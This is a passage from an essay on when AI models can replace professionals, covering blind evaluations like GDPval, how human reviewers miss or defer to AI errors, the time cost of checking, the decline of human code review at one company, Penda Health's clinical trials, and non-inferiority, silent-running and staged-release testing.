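Inputs are often tidier in a study than in deployment. Before a case reached MYCIN, somebody had examined the patient, decided what mattered and written it down. GDPval's tasks also come with everything the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of removing some of this context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. No professionals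 attempted the shortened tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether their performance would have dropped as much.

A blind study cannot show that someone is answerable for the outputs, because that depends on an arrangement between people, not on the quality of the outputs. If a doctor signs a harmful prescription, the patient knows whom to complain to and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence. If a model wrote it, the hospital might blame the developer for a faulty product while the developer blames the hospital for misusing it. The hospital and the developer need to settle who is responsible before the first prescription goes out. Giving responsibility to an employee who must approve hundreds of prescriptions a day would meet this requirement only formally.

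Noticing failures also takes some planning. A doctor who chose the wrong drug may find out when the patient comes back. If the model chose the drug, the hospital has to make sure that someone who can correct the model finds out.

### Whether a reviewer would catch the errors

Many organisations plan to have a person check the model's work, but reviewers who resemble the raters in the blind study, and see only what those raters saw, will probably miss the same errors.

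Suppose a model writes 1,000 letters to patients, and ten of them contain one serious error each. Five of the errors, such as an impossible dose, are visible in the letter itself. The other five, such as leaving out a blood thinner the patient takes, are visible only to someone who opens the patient's notes, so raters who read only the letters could not have noticed them. If the hospital has doctors like the raters approve each letter without opening the notes, and they catch four of the five visible errors, six bad letters still go out, though a hospital that relied on what the raters could see would expect only one.

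Review can still be useful despite this argument. Raters may notice an error and prefer the text that contains it anyway, as some probably did with the discharge summaries, and a reviewer could correct the error. Review is weak protection only against errors that the raters couldn't see or tended to overlook.

Reviewers can also do worse than independent raters, because they see the model's answer before they form their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.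 No hospital would knowingly use software wrong this often, so the figures don't predict how many errors would get through in practice.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked on six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received answers with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received correct ones.

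In another experiment, by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients and missed two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal properly with each error.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are often easy to spot because the sentence stops making sense, but omissions are harder to find, according to the same review.

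*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which software could not reliably tell notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring, but it is another failure to find a difference, and a physician can follow a bad suggestion without copying its wording.

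An organisation can respond to the argument by giving its reviewers something the raters lacked. More time is the simplest option, but reviewers with nothing to check the text against will mostly just reread it. Access to the records helps more, because reviewers can then catch plausible mistakes of the kind that the Dutch clinicians had no way to check. But reading the records is slow, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

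Checklists help reviewers catch omissions by listing what should be there. A doctor who has to tick a box for blood thinners is less likely to overlook a missing one, but no list covers mistakes its writers didn't foresee. Specialised software works better for some errors. A program that compares the drugs in the letter with those in the patient's record can find the missing blood thinner in seconds and isn't affected by fatigue. A second language model is more flexible but may miss the same errors as the first. Asking the model to explain its output is less promising, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

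Whatever help reviewers get, their organisation can test them by planting errors in a few outputs and counting how many they catch.

### What checking costs

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first, checking its work and redoing the task if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

In GDPval, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons. If only those wins are good enough to use and the professional redoes the other 61%, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, although the model alone is 90 times as fast as a person.

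| Model | Outputs good enough | Expected minutes | Times as fast as a professional alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 175 | 2.3 |
| Perfect and instant model | 100% | 109 | 3.7 |

(The row for GPT-5.5 counts ties as good enough and assumes that the model and the reviewer take as long as they did with GPT-5.)

Trying the model saves time when w exceeds R/H, about 27%, plus a little for the model's own time. But as long as each review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model can't make the work more than about 3.7 times as fast (404/109).

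This gives firms a growing reason to stop checking. Compared with GPT-5.5, a perfect model would save another 61 minutes of redone work per task, plus the few minutes the model takes. Dropping review would save 170 minutes, because a firm that doesn't check its model's work also doesn't redo any of it. The formula counts the 170 minutes as a gain because it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake.

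Patwardhan and colleagues expect professionals to review faster as they get used to a model, which would raise the cap. Firms also check work done by people, and the formula leaves out that time. If a colleague's review of the professional's work also took 109 minutes, a perfect model would make the whole process 4.7 times as fast. But the formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises work that isn't good enough. GDPval's experts disagreed on 29% of comparisons even with a human version beside the model's, and a reviewer in an ordinary office wouldn't have a human version to compare.

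### Twice the code, less human review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company told its developers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers.

The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, although He and colleagues can firmly attribute only part of this increase to AI. The total number of requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

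| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Human review became rarer for all code, and AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get it once He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size.

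The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps many of the reviews that disappeared had never caught much. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and much of the AI-written code was just a few months old when the study ended. He et al. point out that revert rates also miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

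Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in open-source AI projects. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate for contributors the paper calls fleet operators fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that handing review to AI eliminates the problem of too much code to review.

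Speeding up one step also doesn't speed up the whole process by the same amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as review. In four app marketplaces, they also found that the number of new apps had grown but total use in the first three months after launch had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

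### What happened to patients

Few studies of clinical AI track patient outcomes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has taken part in two large ones that do. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have completed a three-year diploma and a one-year internship. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must look at a red warning before they continue, but they make all the decisions.

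*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Among patients reached by telephone afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

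*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Experts again preferred the AI group's records, which had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and for treatment. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

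After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the estimate reversed to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The uneven spread of the two groups across clinics may explain the reversal. Experts saw a clear improvement in the records, but the trial could not confirm any improvement in patients' health. The tool may still have helped a little, since most patients in primary care recover anyway, leaving few failures to prevent.

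According to the trial's discussion section, finding no difference in harm is not evidence of equal safety, although the abstract calls the assistance "safe". Serious events were so rare (27 hospital admissions and six deaths in the whole trial) that detecting a modest difference would probably take more than 100,000 patients.

People who supervise a model can trust it too little as well as too much. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the tool and considered about 92% of them safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 19.5%. The panel thought the officers' decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

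Both studies tested a model that checks a clinician's work, so we can infer little from them about a clinic where the model makes the decisions without a clinician.

### Testing before replacing anyone

A non-inferiority trial is like an equivalence test with a limit in only one direction, so a treatment can't fail it by being too good. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment has another advantage, such as a lower price, and only needs to be nearly as good as the old one.

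Agweyu and colleagues did not decide beforehand how many extra treatment failures they would accept. If they had set the limit at five per 1,000 patients, AI Consult would have passed for that outcome, because their range ended at one extra failure per 1,000. Setting a limit after seeing the results would not be a fair test, because they could choose one that AI Consult had already met.

To test replacement with the same limit, researchers would need about 12,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of success, assuming treatment fails for 2% of patients under both the model and the clinicians. They would need more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. They should compare every new version of the model with the clinicians, not with the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each add five failures per 1,000 could all pass while the failure rate rises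 from 2% to 4.5%.

Such a trial exposes patients to the model's mistakes, so researchers need some evidence of safety before they start. They can get it from silent running, in which the model works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a month could have a model write a second version of each for three months. If inspectors found no serious errors in the 3,000 versions, the rate of serious errors would probably be below one in 1,000. To save time, they could check only the letters in which the model and the doctor disagree about something important, but they would miss the mistakes that both make.

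Silent running tests the model on real inputs without risk to patients, but it can't show how staff would respond to the model's work or how patients would have fared with it.

In a staged release, an organisation lets a model do real work in a few places and expands only if the results are good. Penda roughly followed this approach. Its staff tried to make the tool fail and audited 100 cases from an early version. They found no harmful advice, though the true rate could still have been about 3%. Clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned it to run automatically and gave the new version to half its clinicians before the randomised trial began.

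Starting with a small deployment limits the damage from errors that all copies of a model share. If a model makes a grave error once in 500 cases, a first stage of 500 cases will contain one on average, and a launch across 50,000 cases will contain about 100. The first stage has a 63% chance of including at least one such error, but this helps only if somebody notices it. The organisation should decide beforehand what would make it stop, and it should remain able to return to human experts, which a hospital can't easily do if it has already dismissed its doctors.

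### Where parity may be enough

Parity may be enough on its own for tasks where mistakes do little harm, someone will notice them quickly and the organisation can undo them. The golf club's guide to managing reservations, one of the GDPval tasks, is a good candidate. If experts like the model's version as much as the professional's, the club can use it, and if an employee finds a wrong step, someone can correct the file and reprint it. The same is true of ideas for a shop's window display or a first draft of an invitation that the host will read before sending.

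The raters should be people who will use the work or who know what its users need. The number of people who receive the work also matters, because a small mistake in a message to a million customers can add up to a large loss even if each customer loses only a minute.

Some tasks are only partly low-stakes. A restaurant can let a model translate the names of its dishes after a few bilingual diners have found the translations as good as a professional's. Someone should still check the list of allergens against the recipes, because diners can't tell which dishes contain nuts by comparing two menus.
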